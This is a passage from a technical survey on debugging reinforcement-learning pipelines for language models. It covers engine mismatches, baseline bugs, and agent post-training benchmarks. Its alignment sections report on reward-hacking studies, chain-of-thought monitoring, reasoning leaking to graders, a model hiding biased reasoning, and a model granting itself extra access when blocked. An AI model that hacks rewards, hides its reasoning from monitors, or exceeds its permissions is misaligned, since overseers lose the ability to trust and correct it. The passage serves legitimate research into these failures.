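3. Repeat the run with a constant or random reward.
4. Rebuild one batch by hand.
5. Swap one component, setting or version at a time.
6. Change the objective or the hyperparameters.

The early checks take minutes and have a known correct result. The later ones take more runs or more of the engineer's time, and their results need more interpretation. Changing the objective comes last because it can make the reward curve look healthy while the fault remains.

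**Comparing log-probabilities.** This check comes first because the importance ratios and the KL estimate both depend on these numbers. The engineer should also read a few rollouts. According to Relax's *Debugging Guide*, garbled text from the very first step usually means that the software loaded or converted the checkpoint incorrectly. For the numerical comparison, NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, part of the documentation for its NeMo RL package, uses

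$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{\,|\log p_t - \log q_t|}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the training and generation engines' probabilities for sampled token $t$. A value of 1 is a perfect match. If both engines use the same precision, NVIDIA investigates anything above 1.05. It recommends testing texts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and batches of 1, 8 and 32.

A score below 1.05 doesn't rule out a serious mismatch. If 99% of tokens match exactly and the other 1% differ by a factor of 3, the score is only 1.02. A steady log-probability gap of 0.01 per token gives a score of only 1.01, although the gap compounds over a long answer. The formula also covers only tokens the generation engine sampled, so it can't detect a token that this engine wrongly never produces. NVIDIA notes that a second test on text sampled from the training engine would be stricter, but finds the first test sufficient in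 practice.

vLLM's *Debugging*, a guide to the RL package vime, adds a comparison within the trainer. The policy and the reference model start with the same weights, so their log-probabilities should be exactly equal on the first step. The engineer should also repeat the comparison between engines after a few weight transfers. Both engines start from the same checkpoint, so a tensor missing from the transfer makes no difference until training has changed it.

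**Training on a tiny task** tests the whole loop at once. The best answer should be obvious and quick to learn, such as stopping immediately in the TRL test that exposed phantom clipping. The test has to use the same engines, number formats and loss as the real run, since a simplified pipeline may not contain the fault.

If the policy fails on the simplified task, the engineer can reproduce the failure in minutes instead of hours. If it succeeds, the fault probably involves something the task left out, such as long answers, tools or the real reward function. Success doesn't fully rule out a mismatch between the engines, because some mismatches took hundreds of steps to cause a collapse.

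**Using a constant reward.** With a constant reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero, so the weights shouldn't change unless there is weight decay or an extra loss term. A KL penalty shouldn't affect the first update either, because the policy still equals the reference model. If the code wrongly differentiates the $k_1$ estimate of the KL as a loss, the gradient is nonzero from the start. The test is less clear with PPO, because its value model makes wrong predictions at first, which produce nonzero advantages.

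One control is to replace the real reward with a random one that doesn't depend on the answer. The advantages are still full-sized, but they favour no behaviour on average. If the benchmark score rises about as much as it did with the real reward, the real reward probably didn't cause the improvement. The control isn't perfectly neutral when the pipeline makes several updates per batch, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Running the control with several seeds also shows how much scores vary by chance.

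**Rebuilding one batch.** Rollouts differ from run to run, so the engineer needs a fixed batch to work on. vime can save rollouts and later load them into the trainer without starting vLLM, and slime also has separate modes for debugging generation and training. The engineer decodes the saved tokens, marks which ones the model wrote, scores the answers, and computes the advantages and the loss in a few lines of new code. The code is new because calling the pipeline's functions would reproduce any bugs in them. The first value that differs from the pipeline's narrows the search to one step.

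The reward function should also be tested on deliberately wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists realistic errors, such as a checker that takes the first number in a response as the final answer, or one that accepts printed text as proof that a program works. In controlled experiments, even simple search reliably found wrong answers that earned a high reward. If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma first checks whether rewards vary within groups and whether the code extracts the answers correctly.

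**Swapping one thing at a time.** Developers switched settings to diagnose more than 60% of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied, and compared the engine with another framework for about half. In an example from verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, the mean importance ratio at step 1 was below 1 with the option `step_execution` on and exactly 1 with it off. The option's code stored intermediate results in bfloat16 instead of float32, and the trainer then computed log-probabilities from the rounded values.

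Swapping can mislead when there are several faults. If an engineer repairs one of two faults and the reward stays low, it looks as if the repaired part was never faulty. It's safer to start from a setup that works and introduce the changes one by one. That isn't always possible, for example when the change is a complete rewrite of the engine.

### The move from vLLM V0 to V1

ServiceNow's PipelineRL team faced such a rewrite when it moved from vLLM 0.8.5, which used the V0 engine, to 0.18.1, which uses V1. The team described the move in *vLLM V0 to V1* (May 2026). Its only goal was for the same training job to produce the same curves as before. The job used GSPO, a method related to GRPO that uses one importance ratio for the whole answer.

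The run's trainer log-probabilities, reward, KL and entropy moved away from those of the reference run early in training, and the clip rate showed the difference most clearly. The developers at first suspected that the objective needed a correction for off-policy data. They made progress only when they looked instead for faults in how the inference engine reported probabilities and handled requests.

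The first fault was a mismatch in the log-probabilities. By default, vLLM V1 computes them from the model's raw output, before it applies the temperature and any filters, but PipelineRL needed those of the distribution that vLLM samples from. Setting `logprobs-mode` to `processed_logprobs` fixed this. The mean importance ratio was then extremely close to 1, but the clip rate, KL and entropy were still wrong.

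A mean ratio of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the engine samples from $q$ and reports $q$ correctly, and $q$ gives every possible token some probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p}{q}\right] = \sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = \sum_a p(a) = 1$$

however different $p$ is. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens 0.5 each, and the engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, and their average under the engine's samples is exactly 1. But if the engine samples with probabilities 0.77 and 0.23 and reports the raw values 0.70 and 0.30, a trainer that applies the temperature correctly gets an average of 1.02. The mean can therefore reveal that the engine reports the wrong distribution, but not that the two engines disagree. For that, the engineer has to look at individual ratios or their spread.

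The second fault was a set of changed defaults. The first V1 run left prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling unset, so vLLM's new defaults applied. It also included an improvised override of one attention setting. The comparison therefore mixed the new engine with several other changes. The developers explicitly turned off prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling. Prefix caching was a particular concern because its entries could become stale.

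The developers next turned to the in-flight weight updates. V0 had paused between computations, loaded the new weights and continued without clearing its cache. The closest equivalent in V1 was to pause with `mode="keep"` and `clear_cache=False`. The developers could have made V1 stricter by finishing all requests and clearing the cache at every update, but that would have tested a different procedure from the one in the reference run. They also tracked how many steps the engine's weights lagged behind the trainer's. Later in training, this lag was more persistent in the first V1 run than in the corrected run.

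The last difference was in the final projection, the layer that turns the model's internal values into logits. The trainer computed this layer in float32, but the new engine didn't. Once the developers matched the precision, the V1 reward followed the V0 curve closely. The MiniMax-M1 team had earlier traced a mismatch to the same layer and fixed it the same way.

The developers also tried kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, but the mismatch remained, and the lag and clip rate were higher. Fixing the log-probabilities alone had also failed, so these two tests rule out two simple explanations. The developers don't report testing each of the other fixes separately, so the relative importance of caching, scheduling, weight updates and precision is unclear. Matching V0 also doesn't prove that the new setup is correct, because it could reproduce a fault in V0.

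The developers held back truncated importance sampling and similar corrections until the engines matched, because with a correction in place, a better curve could have meant either that the engine was now right or that the correction was compensating for its errors. They still plan to add corrections for the staleness caused by running generation and training at the same time.

### A reward drop with a different cause

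The developers of prime-rl, another RL package, saw a similar symptom when they upgraded to vLLM 0.10.2. The reward curve got worse in one of their automated tests, a short training job that takes about five minutes on two H100s. In a forum thread, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, they wrote that they suspected vLLM's sampler. This was reasonable, because the new version computed log-probabilities after filtering out unlikely tokens, while their own earlier patch had computed them right after temperature scaling.

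They tested this by moving the calculation back to its old place. The reward curve didn't change, so the new definition wasn't the cause. Commenters in the thread then suggested numerical differences between vLLM versions, but the fault was in prime-rl's own trainer, in the code that loaded checkpoints under PyTorch 2.8. Disabling that code restored the reward, and the developers closed the matter as a false alarm for vLLM.

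Running the new trainer code with the old vLLM, or giving the old and new trainers the same saved rollouts, would have pointed to the trainer sooner. The short test still helped, because each wrong guess took minutes to rule out, when it could have taken a day on a full-sized run.

### What automatic tools detect

People run many of these checks only when they suspect a fault. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes TrainCheck, a tool that runs checks continuously. It records function calls and weight changes in training programs that work. It infers rules from these records, along with the conditions under which each rule holds. One rule is that an optimizer step must change the model's weights. TrainCheck then monitors a new program and reports violations.

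During the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs, a bug in DeepSpeed clipped gradients on only the first GPU for layers that every GPU should have kept in identical copies. The copies drifted apart while loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. TrainCheck used a run on two GPUs to infer the rule that these copies must match. When the bug was reproduced, TrainCheck reported the error one iteration after the faulty clipping began.

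In a test on 20 reproduced real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one iteration of the fault. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and pointed close to it in the other 8. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient norms caught only 2 of the 20. TrainCheck missed a trainer that stopped early because it had miscalculated the number of steps, and a function that saved a corrupted checkpoint. Its false positive rate was below 2% when it learned from five or six similar programs, but users may still have to sort through alarms. In one case, about half of 100 reported violations were irrelevant.

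These results don't carry over directly to RL. The rules in the detection test came from ordinary training examples, and many RL faults break none of them. For example, if the advantages are wrong or the temperature is missing, the optimizer still runs and the weights still change. TrainCheck stores hashes of tensors, which show whether two tensors are identical but not how much they differ, so it can't distinguish harmless rounding differences between two engines from a serious mismatch. It also can't inspect compiled code or low-level GPU kernels.

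NVIDIA's scripts for NeMo RL test for specific known faults. They detect these faults reliably, but someone has to find a fault before a script can be written for it. One script sends vLLM a prompt, appends the generated text to it and sends the result back, as a multi-turn rollout would. The test passes with vLLM 0.13.0. In NVIDIA's example with 0.14.0, prefix caching corrupts the second request, and 2,047 of its 2,048 log-probabilities aren't valid numbers.

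Gu and colleagues automated the comparison with a reference framework. Ekka uses language models to match the parts of a model in vLLM or SGLang with those in Transformers, then compares their outputs layer by layer. To allow for rounding, it computes

$$\frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $X_T$ is the output of the engine under test, $X_R$ the reference's output at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ the reference's output at full precision. A value near 1 means that the engine's error is about as large as ordinary rounding error. Ekka looks for the first component where the value rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real errors, its first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time, at about $30 per case. It covers only model code and kernels, so changed defaults or faulty weight updates, like those in the PipelineRL case, are outside its scope. It also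 needs a reference that is correct.

Since January 2026, TRL has included Microsoft's Post-Training Toolkit, which monitors runs and issues warnings. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that in runs where the policy used tools, the largest log-ratios grew steadily in text that followed a tool result, while the overall averages for loss, reward and entropy stayed stable. The toolkit therefore tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio separately for text before and after tool calls.

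Microsoft reproduced the pattern only in small, short experiments, so it's unclear how often the warning precedes a real collapse. The warning also wouldn't show whether the cause is the changing policy, an engine mismatch or a wrongly encoded tool result. A fault in the reward function may leave the ratios normal, since both engines can compute the same probability for an answer that the checker scored wrongly.

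## What pipeline faults do to research results, including alignment experiments

Some faults go unnoticed until long after researchers have published results that depend on them. The best-documented case concerns mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and RL in a single stage. Several papers reported that these methods outperformed the usual approach of running SFT first and then RL. In April 2026, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in the software used to train the SFT models for comparison.

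### Two bugs in the baseline

DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping Adam's running averages in the computer's main memory and running the optimizer step on the CPU, which requires copying the gradient from the GPU to main memory. When a batch is split into micro-batches, the GPU adds up their gradients, and the code should copy the running total after each one. But the copy instruction was in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches, the optimizer therefore missed the gradients from the last seven.

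The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. It affected any package that used this option with DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 1 or 2, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. The fix, which DeepSpeed has since merged, moves one function call out of the branch.

The second bug, in OpenRLHF, is the averaging error described earlier, in which a token's weight depends on how the software splits the batch. To separate the two effects, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They used three seeds per setup and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

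| SFT setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, loss weighting fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, an independent implementation | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer bug explains nearly all of the gap. The effect of the loss weighting is less certain, because a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 points is close to the variation between seeds. Running more seeds would have made 48.3 look like a more precise estimate without exposing either bug.

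The optimizer bug lowered only the baselines' scores because at least some of the SFT baselines came from packages that use DeepSpeed. The mixed-policy methods run in verl, which doesn't use it. The averaging error was less one-sided because early versions of verl had it too, and the researchers had to patch it when they reimplemented two of the methods.

Averaging each method's published scores on the same six benchmarks shows how much the baseline matters:

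| Method | Why its SFT baseline was weak | Published score | Lead over SFT with both bugs | Lead over corrected SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Trained in OpenRLHF | 52.7 | +4.4 | −1.3 |
| ReLIFT | Trained in Llama-Factory, exact settings unpublished | 52.6 | +4.3 | −1.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | Copied from LUFFY | 53.8 | +5.5 | −0.2 |
| HPT | Setup not described, presumably the same | 53.8 | +5.5 | −0.2 |
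| SRFT | Learning rate ten times lower, no bug | 55.9 | +7.6 | +1.9 |

Only SRFT still beats the corrected SFT model before that model gets any RL. Adding 500 steps of GRPO raises the corrected model's score to 58.9. SRFT still leads on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, 62.5 to 59.9. Mixed-policy training might also help a model that has already had proper SFT, but none of these papers tested that.

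The bugs may also have led researchers to misjudge a model. Earlier papers gave Llama-3.1-8B a simplified prompt because it reportedly couldn't follow the full one. After correct SFT, it followed the full prompt without trouble, so the earlier failure may have been due to poor training rather than a limit of the model. Alignment research is especially vulnerable to such mistakes because many of its results are claims about what a model will or won't learn.

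### Alignment experiments that are RL runs

Training from human or AI feedback is the oldest example. In the summarization study by Huang and colleagues, which used PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty, two of the smallest policies earned high rewards for bad summaries, which researchers call over-optimization. The reward model probably caused this, because the total reward stayed high even after the KL penalty was subtracted.

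An ineffective penalty would produce much the same results. Suppose the code had differentiated $k_1$ as a loss, which has no effect on average. The policy would drift, the reward would climb and the summaries would get worse. A researcher who assumed the penalty worked would conclude that reward models of this size are unsafe to optimize against, and might train a larger one when a working penalty would have been enough. A simple check is to repeat the run with $\beta$ ten times higher. If the measured KL doesn't fall, the penalty probably isn't working.

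Researchers also study reward hacking through RL runs. In OpenAI's work on chain-of-thought monitoring, the policy had to make all the unit tests pass in a partly written code repository, alternating between written reasoning and actions such as editing files. A second model read the reasoning, actions and outputs and flagged attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the policy discovered two hacks that affected nearly all the environments.

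Researchers also want to know whether a policy that learns to cheat will behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic considered this for Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes gave itself more access when something blocked it. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple case of misgeneralization, in which a game-playing model was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and learned to run right. Anthropic adds that successful reward hacks during training may have played some role, and that errors in building the training environments may have contributed too. A pipeline fault is therefore one candidate explanation for a safety-relevant behaviour in a production model.

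A broken update can make it look hard to train such a behaviour into a model. Suppose the tasks are too hard to solve honestly, the policy hacks the tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and each batch has 128 prompts with eight rollouts each. About one group per batch then contains a successful hack, and the other groups give no signal because the rewards within each are equal. If only the first of eight micro-batches reaches the optimizer, about seven in eight hacks have no effect on the policy. A study that stopped after a few hundred steps could report that RL doesn't readily teach cheating, or that some countermeasure had prevented it. Failing to send the new weights to the generation engine would be worse, because the hacking rate would never change.

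People are less likely to look for a bug when a result is reassuring, as when hacking doesn't spread during training. A good control is to use the same pipeline to reward something harmless that is equally rare at the start, such as an unusual variable name. If that doesn't spread either, the experiment provides no evidence about hacking.

A third group of experiments tests whether a model's written reasoning stays faithful under training, meaning it mentions what drove the answer. *Do models say what they learn?* used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to decide on loan applications, with datasets built around simple biases such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to base its decisions on attributes like nationality or gender but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. The write-up describes the work as incomplete.

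A pipeline can produce this result by mistake if it loses the reasoning between sampling and training, for example because a chat template deletes it. The update would then teach the policy to go straight from the application to the decision. The policy might keep writing about income and credit history while deciding by nationality. This would look like a model hiding what it has learned, although the reasoning that was supposed to reveal it had received no direct training. Comparing the number of trained tokens with the number of sampled tokens would expose the fault in minutes.

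Other experiments compare two policies, one trained with a grader that reads the reasoning and one with a grader that doesn't. If the second grader receives the reasoning by accident, both policies' reasoning is under the same pressure. The difference between the policies disappears, and researchers conclude that the pressure is harmless. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally shown reasoning to graders in production training.

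### When the reward could see the reasoning

Both companies read their models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A model that loses reward for writing about a bad plan may stop writing about it and still carry it out, so developers try to keep the reasoning hidden from whatever computes the reward.

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that gave reward code, sometimes including preference models, access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. The affected episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the report gives no separate percentage for them.

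Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but that some effect on its ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets is plausible. It also reports that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well with a paraphrase of its reasoning in place of the original. That is good evidence against a hidden code in the wording, at least in mathematics, but it can't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

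Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. For Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid the exposure at all. For Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The post also notes that Anthropic's risk assessments didn't rely much on the reasoning being trustworthy, which limits the damage to those assessments.

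The problem continued in later models. According to Webull, Anthropic estimates in its August 2026 risk report that reasoning leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls. A separate data bug taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes this error as training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run.

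OpenAI found its own cases by building a system that detects training on reasoning and applying it to past runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that 1.5% of trajectories were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the harm was small. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and a measure of how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

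The reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining concern is a rare effect that neither measurement would detect. Suppose the policy mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. That would be 15 trajectories in a million (the review calculated 150). The average reward would barely change, but over a long run the policy could learn to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

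OpenAI also trained models with deliberate pressure on their reasoning and found that various amounts of it didn't change the properties it measured, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than any affected released model had received, which is reassuring about those properties. Rare admissions of bad intent may change faster or slower under the same pressure, and Redwood Research asks for experiments that test this.

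Reasoning can also become less informative without a leak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Astra's reasoning was still less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had far more control over how it wrote its reasoning. When told to reason in a particular style, it complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability grew during RL, and OpenAI is still investigating why. If researchers had found a leak in that run, they would have been tempted to blame it for these changes, quite possibly wrongly.

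Ordinary health checks on an RL run can't catch a leak, because nothing is numerically wrong. Redwood Research suggests reading the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes. This has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one leak if 8% of episodes leak, but only a 1% chance if 0.01% do. An automated test scales better. It changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the trajectory alone, and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual noise. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood guesses that noticing the larger Anthropic error would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

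### Replication in a second framework

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* recommends checking results in independently written software. In its own case, OpenRLHF and verl differed by 5.5 points on the same data, and the gap closed after the two fixes. A disagreement alone doesn't show which package is wrong, but OpenRLHF's ordinary GPU optimizer provided a further comparison. The patched CPU version of the optimizer matched both the GPU version and verl in average loss and gradient norm.

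A second framework exposes a fault only if it differs in the part that contains the fault. Moving the baseline from OpenRLHF to TRL with the same offloading option would have reproduced the optimizer bug, since both rely on DeepSpeed. Even an early version of verl would not have exposed the averaging error. RL pipelines share a lot of other software too, so a fault in vLLM can affect two trainers that both sample with it.

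A replication also repeats any bad choices it copies from the original experiment. When the researchers reran SRFT's baseline in verl with its published settings, they got 48.3, the same average as OpenRLHF with both bugs. The code was correct, but the baseline was still 5.5 points too low. Similarly, a reward function that leaks the reasoning will still leak it if someone copies it unchanged into a second framework.

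The computation needed to check a result depends on what has to be repeated. SFT followed by 50 steps of RL took an estimated $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, against $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. Repeating only the SFT baseline would therefore have taken LUFFY's developers less than 55% of the computation for one run of their own method, which is little for a check that would have changed the paper's conclusion. Repeating the methods themselves takes more computation, and the researchers ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each. Someone also has to port the code, which may well cost more than the computation.

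A partial replication is often enough to find an update bug. The reported gradient norms were much lower with the faulty optimizer than with verl, so a short comparison on the same data would probably have revealed the bug without any benchmark scores. For an RL experiment, both trainers can process the same saved rollouts. A full second run is most useful when the main finding is that training had no effect, because a broken update produces the same result.

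## How well agents build reinforcement learning pipelines

Researchers have begun to score AI agents on the whole job of post-training, from choosing the data to submitting a trained model. In the best-known benchmark, agents could use any training method but almost never used RL. In a second benchmark, which includes tasks that call for RL, one run did extremely well, but few agents got RL to work reliably.

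### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model (pre-trained only), a target benchmark, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. The agent also got an evaluation script and a timer, but no training code, data or hyperparameters. It had to submit a trained model that scored as high as possible on the target benchmark.

The four base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The seven targets were:

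- AIME 2025 and GSM8K, for mathematics
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions
- HumanEval, in which the model completes short Python functions
- BFCL, which tests whether the model writes a function call with exactly the right arguments
- the creative-writing part of ArenaHard
- an easier selection from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations

That makes 28 combinations of model and target. The main agents attempted each combination three times and the others once.

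An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its work loop. The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but 7.7% with the open-source OpenCode, which is about what the base models score without training.

| Model or agent | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1 |
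| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Base models | 7.5 |

The top three agents are too close together to rank, because their totals varied by one to two and a half points between runs.

The companies that made the base models also made the official models. They used far more computation than the agents, but they wanted a general assistant, whereas each agent trained a model for a single test. The agents sometimes beat the official models on narrow targets. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, while Google's official version scored 67%.

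In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from it, and started training on 203,178 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run, but the evaluation then stopped with an error about a missing configuration file. After the agent downloaded the file, the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%.

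The agent did competent work and recovered from two problems without help. Both were easy to notice, though, because one caused a timeout and the other produced an error that named the missing file. The faults described in earlier sections cause neither timeouts nor error messages.

### Which methods the agents used

Rank and colleagues read the training scripts from all the runs. Every agent relied mainly on SFT, using a ready-made trainer from Hugging Face. No agent used PPO. One agent made a single attempt at direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

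GRPO was the only RL method in any script, and only agents running Claude models used it. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks, all with answers that a program can check. Opus 4.6 used it in 3%, only on AIME and GSM8K. In every case, GRPO followed a round of SFT and rewarded a correct final answer.

It's hard to tell whether the RL helped. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest HumanEval average of any agent, 42.4%, but it reached only 25.7% on GSM8K. The base models scored 45.0% on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task once, and the published scores don't separate the effect of GRPO from that of the SFT before it.

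The agents spent their effort on improving SFT. Most task folders contained several versions of the training script, with some reaching a tenth version. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions. Between versions, the agents changed the data, formatting and hyperparameters but kept the same method.

### What a higher score shows

The overall score weights each benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the base and official models' scores, so a point on AIME counts three times as much as a point on BFCL. Readers can use the published weights to calculate how much each benchmark contributed to Opus 4.6's 15.7-point gain over the base models.

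About 5.6 of them came from BFCL, where the average rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another 3.8 came from GPQA, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. Random guessing would score 25%. The base models scored below chance because they often failed to answer in the required format, so most of this gain probably came from teaching them to name one of the options.

Rank and colleagues expect agents to get from 7.5% to about 30% fairly easily in this way, by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. The base models with worked examples in the prompt support this. They had no training, yet their 18.1% beats many of the agents. They fail only on BFCL, at 1.7%. Without BFCL, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, they average 19.4% and Opus 4.6 averages 18.9%. Outside function calling, then, up to ten hours of work by the best agent achieved about as much as a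 better prompt. (The comparison slightly favours the prompt, because the agents' models also had to learn a fixed chat template.)

On AIME, where RL has produced some of its best-known results, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0% and the official models 29.2%.

A rising score on PostTrainBench doesn't necessarily show any skill at RL. SFT doesn't involve an importance ratio, a KL estimator, a second engine or rollouts that go stale, so an agent could rank first using SFT even if it would get all of these wrong.

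### Agent^2 RL-Bench

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks at three levels, designed so that SFT alone would not cover them as well. At the lowest level, the agent trains a model on fixed data with a rule-based score. At the middle level, a judge scores the answers. At the highest level, the model has to act in an environment, and the agent's pipeline must collect the model's own attempts and train on them.

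Each run starts in an isolated workspace with a base model, task data, instructions and a grading service. The agent can submit trained models to the grading service within a fixed budget. The benchmark records every submission and every change to the code. Chen and colleagues tested five agent systems running on six language models.

The best result came on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household tasks by typing commands. The May 2026 revision of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* reports that one run raised the score from 4.85 to 93.28. (The April version gave the starting score as 5.97.) The agent warmed up the model with SFT, then ran GRPO on online rollouts, meaning games that the current policy had just played.

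The warm-up matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt wins or every attempt loses. Suppose the policy wins 4.85% of its games, every game is equally hard, and each group contains eight attempts. Then 67% of groups contain no wins. If SFT raises the win rate to 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both wins and losses.

The second stage requires much more software than SFT. On top of the usual RL cycle, the pipeline has to run several copies of the same game and pass commands and replies between the model and each game until it ends. An agent that built a working version of this loop within its budget did something almost no run in PostTrainBench attempted.

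It is less clear how well the agent handled the details. Reward can rise even in a flawed pipeline, especially on ALFWorld, where the game takes little compute to run and success is unambiguous. A score of 93.28 rules out faults that stop learning altogether, but not a wrong normalization or a moderate mismatch between engines, which might show up only on a longer or harder run.

In April, Chen and colleagues reported a gain of only 2.75 points on DeepSearchQA, which tests questions that need extended searching. This gain was within the noise of the evaluation. Across the benchmark, online RL was the best final method only on ALFWorld, and most of the other successful runs used supervised training.

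The agent's language model made a large difference on the interactive tasks. With the same task, tools and scaffold, replacing one model with another raised the improvement from almost nothing to 78 points. This suggests that the model's skill matters, but according to the revised version, these results come from single runs, so part of the difference could be luck.

The April version of the abstract credited the ALFWorld result to an "RL-only agent", although the run had started with SFT. The May version, which fits the evidence better, calls it one "RL-oriented run" and adds that stable RL by agents remains rare under fixed budgets.

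### Newer scores, and which ones can be compared

Scores on PostTrainBench have risen since March. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. In July the benchmark's developers released version 1.1, which they hardened against cheating. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists version 1.1 scores of 27.2 for GPT-5.5, 28.6 for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0 for Kimi K3 and 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8.

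The base and official models still score 7.5 and 51.1, so the ends of the scale haven't moved, but the scoring between them seems to have changed. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a submitted model that does worse than its base model gets the base model's score. The March table contains several averages below the base models', which would be impossible under this rule. Part of the increase since March may therefore come from the rule, since it can only raise scores.

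To improve the agents themselves, Gao and colleagues turned published datasets and evaluations into 281 post-training tasks, called RSI-Dojo, and had frontier models attempt them. They then used 324 of the recorded sessions to fine-tune two smaller models as agents. The larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench, where it trained the usual models of up to 4 billion parameters.

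They also used PostTrainBench-Lite, a cheaper version that OpenAI introduced in its system card for GPT-5.6. It has three of the base models and four of the targets (AIME, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval), and it allows five hours per task. It scores each task as

$$\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}}\right)\right)$$

where $s$ is the submitted model's score on the target. If the base model scores 20% and the official one 90%, a submission with 55% gets 0.5. A run that breaks the rules gets 0, the same as an untrained model. Published tables multiply the average by 100.

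Gao and colleagues ran all of these agents themselves:

| Agent | PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before fine-tuning | 13.1 | 5.8 |
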